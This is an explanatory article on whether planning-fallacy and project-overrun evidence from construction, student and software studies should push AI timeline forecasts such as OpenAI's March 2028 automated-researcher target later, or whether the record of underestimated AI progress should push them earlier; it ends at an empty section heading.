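# Project overruns and trend extrapolation in AI forecasting

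## What are the two corrections, and why do they disagree?

Forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability or influence, mostly in one of two ways. A plan-based forecast lists the steps to a goal and estimates how long each will take. Trend extrapolation takes a measured series, such as the price of computing or the scores of successive AI models on a standard test, and extends it at its past rate. People who plan projects usually finish later than they said they would, but people who forecast AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly expected it to advance more slowly than it did. Correcting for the first error can move a forecast date later, while correcting for the second can move the same date earlier.

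OpenAI has published such a date, aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI post from September, describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions. OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has already met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

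Someone with long experience of running projects would probably move the March 2028 date later, because the intern was the easier part of the programme and the remaining work includes steps nobody has completed before. Projects like that seldom finish on schedule.

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too slow, which is a reason to move the date earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, has also moved its own dates earlier. In August 2026 its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds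 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. It is arguably harder to reach than OpenAI's milestone, so on their view March 2028 looks late.

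However, Todd found that one group, the leaders of AI companies, erred in the other direction, with forecasts that were slightly too early. What they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18. March 2028 is a company's date, so strictly applying Todd's evidence would mean keeping it or moving it later.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The term "planning fallacy" comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky wrote for the US Defense Department and that is better known in its 1979 printed version. It is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take, even when similar past plans ran late. Kahneman and Tversky noted that scientists and writers do this despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some cases, but the error is also common where people are penalized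 for underestimating.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the information that planners use. Singular information describes the case at hand, and distributional information describes how similar cases turned out. A planner who uses only singular information takes what they called the internal approach, which Kahneman later called the inside view, as in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. A planner who takes the external approach, now called the outside view, sets the details aside and looks at how long such projects usually last.

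The inside view underestimates how long projects take because planners who walk through the steps one by one tend to imagine that nothing goes wrong. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent risks of 10% each leave only a 35% chance of avoiding them all. Adding a margin seldom fixes the estimate, because people start from the original figure and adjust too little. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter joked about this difficulty with Hofstadter's law, which holds that things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. AI forecasters now use it as a casual name for the planning fallacy, and they disagree about whether it applies to trends. The law includes no figure for how much longer things take, so it cannot correct a date by itself. A forecaster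 who wants to correct a date needs a reference class, which is a set of completed past cases similar enough to the present one to predict it.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. According to Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, each member then wrote down how many months the team needed to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He said about 40% had given up, and he could recall none of the rest finishing in under seven years or taking more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly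 below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was in the same range as everyone else's. The team continued and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

One man's recollection of a few teams makes a rough reference class, but it beat the considered estimates of people who taught forecasting for a living. Even so, Kahneman and Tversky did not advise discarding the inside estimate. Their procedure moves it towards the average of the reference class:

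corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, similar novels average 4,000 and r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. When r is 0, the editor's impression has no predictive value, so the corrected estimate is the average for similar novels. They admitted that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

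The outside view is hard to apply to advanced AI. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among questions with little or no distributional information, and the date of an automated AI researcher looks like the same sort of question. Flyvbjerg concedes that new and unfamiliar technologies make a reference class harder to choose, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky's way around the problem was to change the unit. There are no past automated researchers whose dates could be averaged, but a forecaster can list ambitious development projects of many kinds and ask by what percentage each exceeded its plan. This is how evidence about bridges and software becomes relevant to AI dates.

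Trend forecasters can reasonably claim that they learn from the past too, since the earlier years of a series include whatever failed experiments and late deliveries slowed it at the time. Yet *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) counts "extrapolating current trends" among the habits of the inside view. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "trend" can mean different things. A textbook team that writes two chapters in a year and projects that rate forward is extrapolating from a short stretch of its own work, probably the easiest stretch. A series that spans many years and many laboratories' products is much more like a reference class, though it is still only one series.

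### What the student experiments found

Promoters of large public works may deliberately understate costs and delays to win approval, so these projects are poorly suited to studying the psychology of planning. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, therefore studied university students with ordinary tasks. In the first study, 37 students close to finishing an honours thesis gave a best estimate of their submission date, plus the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, the students' best estimate was 33.9 days and they took 55.5, an overrun ratio (actual duration divided by planned duration) of about 1.6. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 48.6 days. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not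 submitted two semesters later.

The second study covered school assignments and chores that 104 students meant to finish within a week. Telling some of them that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions made no difference, which counts against the idea that students were merely trying to look good. In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to finish a one-hour computer tutorial. One group received no prompt before predicting when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third did the same and also described how the tutorial might follow that pattern.

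| Task and type of estimate | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Thesis, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| Tutorial, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| Tutorial, past recalled | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% |
| Tutorial, past recalled and linked to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% |

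Remembering past delays did little on its own. The bias disappeared only when students had to connect those delays to the task in front of them. Even then, their predictions typically missed by about two days, as before, but some were now too early and others too late. This kind of correction removes the average bias across many forecasts but may not make the next one more accurate.

The students' predictions were also informative. Those who expected to take longer on their thesis generally did, with a correlation of 0.77. If the tutorial students had assumed they would finish a day before the deadline, as they usually did, they would have been far too pessimistic, so their history justified only a partial adjustment.

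In another study the researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of their remarks concerned how they would carry out the work, 3% concerned what might go wrong and 7% concerned past experience. This fits the account of the inside view well, although students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time. According to *Backward planning*, later researchers found the same underestimation across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

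The fifth study matters most for AI, though people cite it less often. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish. The observers made more use of the other person's past and overestimated the time. Most people who publish AI forecasts are also observers, since they don't work at the companies building the systems. Todd found that outsiders expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress. This looks much like the pattern among the students, but a resemblance between homework and frontier research proves little.

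### Medians, ranges and late tails

Careful forecasters give probabilities rather than a single date. Their median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before it and a 10% chance that it comes after. Durations are usually right-skewed, because there is a limit to how early a project can finish but almost none to how late. Most of the thesis students finished within five or ten days of the predicted date, almost nobody finished much sooner, and a long tail finished far later. With that shape, the most likely date usually comes before the median and the average comes after it. Forecasters prefer the median because it can exist even when some projects never finish. If 40% of Fox's teams never finish, they have no average duration, but their median is still between seven and ten years.

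The difference between the most likely date and the median has caused confusion about AI forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of superhuman AI, and later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. The correction is to widen the range, which need not move the median. Weather forecasters largely avoid this problem because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn the result, but forecasters of advanced AI don't get that practice.

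### Three things a date can refer to

A forecast must also specify an event, and AI forecasts give dates for at least three kinds. One is a capability that researchers measure on tests, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Another is a working system in use, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. A leading AI company with this system would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The third is an effect on the economy, such as a change in revenue, employment or output.

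OpenAI's figures show how far apart the first two can be. Its coding agents generally succeeded more often on researchers' tasks between January and July 2026, but a human had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also expects overall research to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

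Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, encountered the same gap in their forecasting model. The model had used time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, but they could not say what time horizon would correspond to it, or whether any finite one would. In August they turned to two other measures, revenue and how much AI tools speed up engineers at AI companies.

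There is also a gap between automating AI research and achieving broad competence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts the evidence that AI progress has accelerated at the AI company Anthropic, which is the main evidence behind the AI Futures Project's November revision. But he argues that this evidence can only help predict when AI research will be automated, since expertise in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Economic effects would come later still, because firms have to buy the systems, reorganise work around them and check the results. Much of that is ordinary project work, which one would expect to run late as other projects do.

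Whether either correction justifies moving the March 2028 date depends partly on the kind of forecast it was measured on. Buehler's students predicted when they would finish their own work, while most of the people Todd scored were predicting what others would build. A company's target, a schedule of steps and an extended trend line are different kinds of forecast, and an error found in one may not carry over to another.

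## How late do large construction projects finish?

Governments usually publish a cost estimate before they approve a railway or bridge and a final figure after it opens, so construction is one of the best fields for comparing plans with results. Most of these records cover costs, though, and cost overruns don't reliably predict delays. Few researchers have collected the planned and actual completion dates that an AI forecaster needs.

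### Cost overruns

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares planned and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The planned costs are the estimates at the formal decision to build, and all costs are adjusted for inflation. The study found that 86% of the projects cost more than planned, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Rail projects averaged 45%, bridges and tunnels 34%, and roads 20%, with wide variation around each figure. Recent projects did no better than those of 70 years earlier.

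The researchers included every project for which they could find reliable figures, so the sample was not random. They expect the true average overruns to be higher, since well-run projects tend to keep better records and managers of badly run ones have reasons to withhold theirs.

Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier (2016), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, found that the Olympic Games went over budget by 156% on average, the highest figure they knew of for any type of megaproject (a very large project, usually costing over $1 billion). They compared the sports-related budget in each city's bid with the final bill for the 19 Games between 1960 and 2016 that had usable accounts. All 19 went over budget, and Montreal in 1976 did so by 720%. The only Games since 1960 to miss their opening date were Tokyo's, which the pandemic moved from 2020 to 2021. A project can cost several times its budget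 and still finish on time, because organisers who can't postpone the opening pay more instead.

*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) cites a study of 245 large dams whose costs exceeded estimates by 96% on average but by a median of only 27%. Averages can mislead here because overruns like these have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. A planner who added 96% to every dam budget would have set aside too much for most of them.

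### Delays

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects collected costs and dates for nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019). The Swiss Energy Foundation, which had already called for a larger safety surcharge on Switzerland's waste storage budget, commissioned the study. The schedule data cover 200 projects, mostly power stations, and measure delay against the plan at the final investment decision. Half of the projects overran their schedules by at least 40% (an overrun ratio of 1.4), and about a fifth took more than twice as long as planned.

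Cost overruns were larger than schedule overruns. Among the 216 nuclear projects with cost data, the median cost overrun was 67%, and a fifth of projects went over budget by more than 200%. The gap widens towards the extremes, with the worst 5% of schedule overruns exceeding 163% and the worst 5% of cost overruns exceeding 427%. The schedule tail is therefore thinner than the cost tail over most of its length, but it still includes some extreme delays. The longest was 2,200%, which means the project took 23 times its planned duration.

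Road projects show the reverse pattern. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, used a database of 863 roads in 34 countries. On average, these roads cost 20% more than planned and took 38% longer. Nine out of ten went over budget and only six out of ten finished late, but delays varied far more than cost overruns.

| Projects | Number | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
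|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% (average) | No data |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% (average) | No data |
| Roads, 2002 study | 167 | 20% (average) | No data |
| Olympic Games | 19 | 156% (average) | No data |
| Roads, 34 countries | 863 | 20% (average) | 38% (average) |
| Nuclear | 216 for cost, 200 for schedule | 67% (median) | 40% (median) |

Delay forecasts based on cost overruns would be too high for nuclear plants and too low for roads. Even within the nuclear data, the correlation between cost overrun and delay is only 0.39.

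### How to turn past overruns into an allowance

Reference class forecasting corrects a project's estimate using the errors in estimates for similar past projects. A planner chooses this reference class, works out the distribution of its overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg traces the method's first official use to the UK Department for Transport in 2004, after the Treasury had concluded that people who appraise public projects are systematically too optimistic.

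The Hong Kong researchers followed this procedure for both cost and time. They began with the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million, then dropped those planned before 1993, when the government changed how it estimated risk. Officials make a new estimate at three stages: when they accept a project in principle, when they earmark resources for it, and when it is ready for tender. The government rarely abandons a road after accepting it in principle, so the researchers treated that stage as the decision to build.

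They then sorted the overruns from smallest to largest and read off an overrun allowance, the amount to add to the plan. In symbols:

Q(p) = the smallest overrun x such that at least a share p of past projects overran by x or less

The planner chooses p by deciding how much risk of overrunning to accept. Accepting a 20% risk means setting p at 80%, so the allowance must be large enough to have covered the overruns on 80% of past projects. An organisation with many projects can often accept a 50% risk, because savings on some offset overspending on others. For a single important project, planners typically accept about 20%.

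| Stage of the estimate | Cost, 50% risk | Cost, 20% risk | Schedule, 50% risk | Schedule, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in principle | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Resources earmarked | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Ready for tender | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

Suppose officials have just approved a road in principle and expect it to open in six years. If they accept a 50% risk of delay, they add 26% to that estimate and announce about seven and a half years, which is also the median forecast. To cut the risk to 20%, they add 75% and announce ten and a half years.

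These allowances apply to a plan with no safety margin. They were calculated after removing the contingencies that project officers had already added for cost risks, because correcting a padded estimate would count the same risks twice. Planners should also avoid adjusting the result because their own project seems special, unless they have strong evidence, since such adjustments reintroduce optimism.

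This procedure keeps the original estimate and enlarges it by the usual percentage error, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's formula moves the estimate towards the class average. Using percentages makes it possible to compare a two-year road project with a ten-year one, but it assumes that delays grow in proportion to planned length.

### Does the correction work?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the Hong Kong cost allowances by leaving out one project at a time. They calculated the allowance from the other 17 and checked whether it would have covered the omitted project's overrun. The allowance for a 50% risk covered nine of the 18 projects, and the allowance for a 20% risk covered 14. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

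This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any 18 different numbers would produce the first result. When one number is left out, the median of the other 17 is above it if it came from the lower half and below it if it came from the upper half, so the score is always nine out of 18. The 20% allowance is bound to score close to its target for much the same reason. The test also covered only cost, and it can't show whether future roads will overrun as past ones did.

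Better evidence comes from studies that compare reference class forecasting with other methods. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) cites two, by Batselier and Vanhoucke in 2016 and by Park in 2021, in which it outperformed the alternatives. A 2020 report for the UK Department for Transport also endorsed it. But Andalib and Mills say the method has spread to many countries despite limited research into how well it works and where it applies.

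British projects planned with the method had smaller cost overruns than those planned without it, according to the Hong Kong study. This is partly because the method produces larger budgets, which are harder to exceed, and partly because the government cancelled some projects after seeing the corrected figures. An official at the transport department told the researchers in 2012 that the allowances had become too high relative to actual costs. If British planners had become more realistic over those years, allowances based on older projects were correcting an error that had already shrunk. A similar problem arises with AI forecasters who have read about the planning fallacy and already added their own margin.

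### How much the choice of class matters

The Swiss nuclear waste repository will be a set of tunnels deep underground, so its overrun could be forecast from past nuclear projects or from past mines. The median cost overrun was 67% for nuclear projects and zero for mines deeper than 300 metres. Oxford Global Projects chose the nuclear class because past waste stores had overrun much as power stations had, while deep mines had overrun significantly less.

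The choice of reference class made little difference to schedule overruns. Median delays were about 40% for nuclear power stations and both kinds of waste store, and 50% for both deep and shallower mines. The mining samples are small, with 15 deep mines and eight shallower ones, but the similarity is encouraging for forecasting completion dates when there is no obvious reference class.

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the variation in cost overruns to how much a project repeats the same work. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, so workers learn from each installation and a fault in one seldom holds up the rest. A nuclear power station is closer to a single huge object that workers assemble on site, often to a design that few of them have built before. In their data, solar projects ran 1% over budget on average and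 nuclear power stations 120%.

New technology is another source of delay. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by companies such as 3M and DuPont. The plants cost over twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half were still producing less than 75% of their intended output, so their owners had to wait more than a year for the production they had planned.

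Some projects may have no suitable reference class. Locatelli thinks the method doesn't apply to nuclear designs that are radically different from past ones. For designs that differ less, he recommends comparing construction times instead of budgets, because times don't need adjusting for inflation, exchange rates or financing.

In September 2026, OpenAI's March 2028 target was 18 months away. At a 50% risk of delay, the allowance for Hong Kong roads at the tender stage would add about six weeks, and the nuclear allowance would add about seven months. At a 20% risk, the road allowance would add roughly five months and the nuclear allowance 19 months. Roads ready for tender are an optimistic comparison for a system that nobody has built before, and the nuclear figures may be too harsh for software that its developers can test and revise every day.

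### Why projects overrun

Researchers disagree about what causes overruns, and the cause affects whether the same correction suits a different kind of planner. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) reasoned that if honest technical errors were to blame, about as many projects should come in under budget as over it, and estimates should improve with experience. They found neither. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because a whole profession would have had to go 70 years without noticing its mistakes. They favored strategic understatement, in which promoters publish low figures to get their projects approved.

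Direct evidence that forecasts are deliberately skewed is harder to get, since people seldom admit to it. American transit planners did admit to the planning researcher Martin Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. The Sydney Opera House is another likely case. It cost 102 million Australian dollars against an announced budget of seven million, and opened ten years late. The architect's son later said that politicians had published about an eighth of the real budget to win approval, and that the overrun against the real budget was about 100%.

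The argument by elimination has weakened since 2002 because some forecasters have improved. Hong Kong's estimates became more accurate over time. The typical Olympic overrun fell from 166% to 51% after organisers began passing knowledge from one host city to the next. Andalib and Mills report that Swedish estimates at the final approval stage came close to actual costs, and that Norwegian projects came in slightly under budget after outside reviewers began checking the estimates. Flyvbjerg has also given optimism a larger role, suggesting in 2006 that it explains overruns better where political pressure is low, and strategic understatement where it is high.

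Other researchers put more weight on scope change, meaning that the project itself grows. Andalib and Mills describe a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns, where costs rose by about 350% on average in the early planning phase and by about 45% during the work. One project began as an upgrade to an old ski jump and ended as two new jumps and a large arena. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) covers further studies that found modest overruns with ordinary causes. Nijkamp and Ubbels, for example, found overruns of 0 to 20% in Dutch projects and attributed them to price rises, incomplete estimates and project changes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out foreseeable items, such as safety and environmental measures, and add them after approval.

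Overruns can also arise when nobody is biased. Locatelli points to the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A government that picks the project with the best ratio of benefits to costs will tend to pick one whose costs were underestimated, even if estimates are accurate on average. Similarly, the AI forecasts that attract the most attention could give dates that are too early, if the earliest forecasts are the ones people notice.

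An AI company that needs investors to believe in an early date would have reason to deliberately understate how long its work will take. An independent forecaster has less reason to do this, so an allowance for delay based on promoters' figures may be too large for outsiders' forecasts.

### The dispute over the baseline

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from, and researchers have argued fiercely over which to use. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the 2002 study's choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and recommended using the later budget in the construction contract, since engineers know much more about a project by then. The managers of two large Scandinavian bridge and tunnel links had made a similar complaint years earlier,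 objecting to being blamed for design changes that politicians had approved before their companies took over (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, *Megaprojects and Risk*, 2003).

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. Contractors should be judged against the contract budget, but judging whether politicians had good information when they approved a project requires the figure they saw at the time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also rejected five American highway studies that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited, because the average project in them cost between $1 million and $5 million, against $349 million in the 2002 sample. They acknowledge that sources often insist on confidentiality, so critics cannot recheck all of their figures. The two sides exchanged more papers in 2019, and Love,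 Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rests on flawed methods.

The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on the baseline. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that costs rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, then fell by 4.5% during construction. In Hong Kong, the average cost overrun was 11% measured from acceptance in principle and −1% measured from the tender stage.

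The average schedule overrun in Hong Kong fell from 58% to 18% between the same two stages. But nine out of ten projects still finished later than officials expected when the projects were ready for tender, even though budgets at that stage were about right on average.

A forecaster should therefore use an allowance from the same stage of planning as the estimate it corrects. A date that a company announces before it knows how to build the system calls for an early-stage allowance, which in Hong Kong was about three times the size of the tender-stage one. Forecasters should also measure overruns against the original estimate, even if it is later revised. London won the 2012 Olympics with a budget that the organisers roughly doubled two years later. When the final cost came in slightly below the new figure, they announced that the Games had finished under budget. If OpenAI moved its target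 to 2029 and then met it, forecasters should still measure the delay from March 2028.

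## How far do software projects overrun, and why?

Software projects resemble AI research more closely than roads or power stations do, and researchers have measured their overruns since the 1980s. Their figures range from a median of zero to an average of 189%, depending on which projects the researchers counted and how they summarised them.

### The CHAOS report

The 189% comes from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. Standish surveyed IT executives, received 365 responses and labelled each project successful, cancelled or "challenged", which meant finished but late, over budget or without all the planned features. It gave 189% as the average cost overrun of the challenged projects. Only 16% of all projects counted as successful.

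In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared the CHAOS report with nine other surveys. Six of the ten, including CHAOS, reported how often or how far projects overran.

| Survey | Responses | Cost overrun | Over budget | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1984 | 72 | 34% (median) | 61% | 65% |
| US, 1988 | 191 | 33% (average) | No data | No data |
| Netherlands, 1989 | 598 | No data | 70% | 80% |
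| US, 1991 | 112 | No data | 63% | No data |
| Canada, 1992 | 89 | 33% (average) | No data | No data |
| CHAOS, 1994 | 365 | 89% or 189% (average) | 84% | 84% |

They concluded that 60–80% of projects run over budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in cost or effort is probably 30–40%.

The CHAOS row has two figures because Standish described its result inconsistently. In one place it wrote that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. A third description included cancelled projects in the average. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, checked 50 web pages that quoted the number and found that half used each reading. Standish's own breakdown of projects by size of overrun implies an average of about 89%.

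Even 89% is more than double what other surveys found, and how Standish collected its data probably explains much of the gap. By its own account, it asked executives to "share failure stories". Its questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. Standish would not tell Jørgensen and Moløkken how it had selected projects, saying that would be like giving away its business for free.

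Standish's later surveys gave much lower average overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998 and 43% by 2002. Software companies are unlikely to have improved that fast, so the later samples probably contained fewer failure stories. According to the software news site InfoQ, Standish held back the 1996 survey while it investigated the unexpected changes. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) put the average overrun at about 30% and found little change since the 1980s.

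The inflated industry average did some harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. Its reviewers called this not that bad because the overrun was smaller than the industry average.

None of the surveys behind the 30% figure used a random sample, most people who received a questionnaire didn't return it, and managers may have understated overruns on their own projects. Larger projects may overrun more often. In the Dutch survey, 28% of all projects overran by at least 10%, compared with 55% of projects of more than 200 person-months, but the 1984 survey found no difference between small and large projects.

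Few of these surveys measured delay, which is their biggest gap for forecasting dates. Only the 1984 survey gives a figure, an average of 22%. Later studies mostly found average delays of between 10% and 23%, but a study of 106 projects at a single company found that they took twice as long as first estimated.

### What a fat tail does to the average

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger sample of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies that agreed to share their records, and the rest from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The sample includes both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

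The median overrun ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The average ratio was 1.8 because a few projects had very large overruns. In the worst case, a small customisation job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

To describe these extremes, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve that falls slowly at large values. They tried every possible starting point for the tail, and the curve fitted best from an overrun ratio of 2.0. Above that point, the density of projects at overrun ratio x is proportional to x^−2.3, where a number smaller than 2.3 would mean a fatter tail. Statistical tests could not distinguish the data from a power law, and a lognormal curve, the usual alternative, fitted clearly worse.

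For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, this gives a simple rule:

share of them that exceed x times the estimate = (x / 2)^−1.3

By this formula, about 41% of projects that reach twice their budget go on to reach four times their budget, and 41% of those reach eight times. With a normal distribution (the bell curve), each further doubling would be far less likely than the one before.

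A fat tail makes the average unstable. Once a project has passed some ratio in the tail, its expected final ratio is that ratio multiplied by (α − 1) / (α − 2), where α is the exponent. For α = 2.3 the multiplier is 4.3. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues re-estimated the exponent on resampled data, they got 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and within one standard deviation the multiplier runs from 2.8 to 7.7. The median final ratio varies much less, from 1.6 to 1.8 times the ratio already reached. For part of the extreme tail, the estimated exponent falls below 2, where no finite average exists. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate an average cost overrun for IT projects, though this conclusion rests on the rarest cases in their data.

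Small surveys will usually miss extreme overruns, which may be one reason why the older averages are near 30%. Such overruns may have raised the average in the 1984 survey. Its median cost overrun was 34%, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues list its average as 67%, and its worst project overran by more than 500%.

These figures are for cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for only 962 projects. Schedule overruns in those projects also fit a power law, with an exponent of 3.3 where the ratio of actual to planned duration is above 1.08. That tail is noticeably thinner than the one for cost, but still fat enough that we should expect a late project to slip further.

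Suppose a team plans to finish in 12 months and is still working after 18. If its delays follow this curve and it doesn't give up, it has an even chance of finishing by about month 24, and its expected finish is around month 32. If it is still working at month 24, the expected finish moves to about month 42, so the expected wait has grown from 14 months to 18 despite six more months of work. People can expect fewer remaining years as they age, but the expected wait for a project grows because a long delay is evidence that the work is harder than the plan assumed.

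The same calculation applies to OpenAI's 18-month target of March 2028. If the system had not arrived by the end of 2028, a forecaster who treated it as an ordinary IT project would give even odds of its arriving by about September 2029. Moving the date back by only a month or two each time the deadline passed would be a mistake.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from components that depend on each other. In their simulation of 300 components, one randomly chosen part overruns and passes its overrun to every part connected to it. Over 5,000 runs, this produced a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The simulation shows that dependence could produce such a tail, but they did not test this on real projects. As in the 2002 transport study, the sample of real projects probably contains too many well-run ones, and it leaves out cancelled ones.

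### Low estimates win contracts

Overruns are most common where software firms compete on price. Jørgensen reports that in-house projects show no general tendency to overrun, and some evidence suggests they tend to underrun. He attributes much of the usual 30% overrun to a winner's curse in how clients choose suppliers, which Locatelli also described in how governments choose between public works.

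Choosing the lowest bid can produce an overrun even when firms' estimates are unbiased, because the client picks the firm that underestimated the most. Suppose a job will cost 100 whoever does it, and each firm bids its honest estimate, which is correct on average with a standard deviation of 20. If three firms bid, the lowest bid will average about 83, and a client who accepts it will see an overrun of roughly 20%. With ten bidders, the lowest bid averages 69 and the overrun is about 45%.

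Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved in general that if forecasts are accurate on average but influence which projects go ahead, the chosen projects will on average turn out worse than forecast. The gap grows as selection gets stricter. This undercuts the argument from 2002 that honest errors would produce about as many underruns as overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some promoters deceive. They also show that choosing by forecast is still worthwhile, because the selected projects do better than a random pick.

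The evidence from software is consistent with this. Jørgensen's *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)* describes an experiment in which 20 developers estimated and then completed the same five tasks. Lower estimates carried a higher risk of overrun. He also analysed almost 800,000 small jobs on an outsourcing website. Jobs were 9% more likely to fail when the client chose a bid 25% below the average instead of an average one, even when the suppliers were equally skilled. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) concluded that selection can explain much of the overrun in software, but noted that the field data allow other explanations.

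An allowance based on competitive contracts is therefore too large for a plan that wasn't chosen for being cheap or quick. An AI company's research programme is in-house work, so on this evidence applying the 30% average to its estimates would overcorrect them. But the company's managers may have compared several routes to an automated researcher and picked the one with the shortest estimate, in which case that estimate is probably too short.

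Jørgensen identifies another cause besides selection. Estimators who learn what a client hopes to pay, or how much time is available, unknowingly give estimates too close to that figure, and nobody has found a reliable way to undo the effect. To set a range around an estimate, Jørgensen advises using the errors in past estimates, much as reference class forecasting does.

### Adding up the likeliest steps

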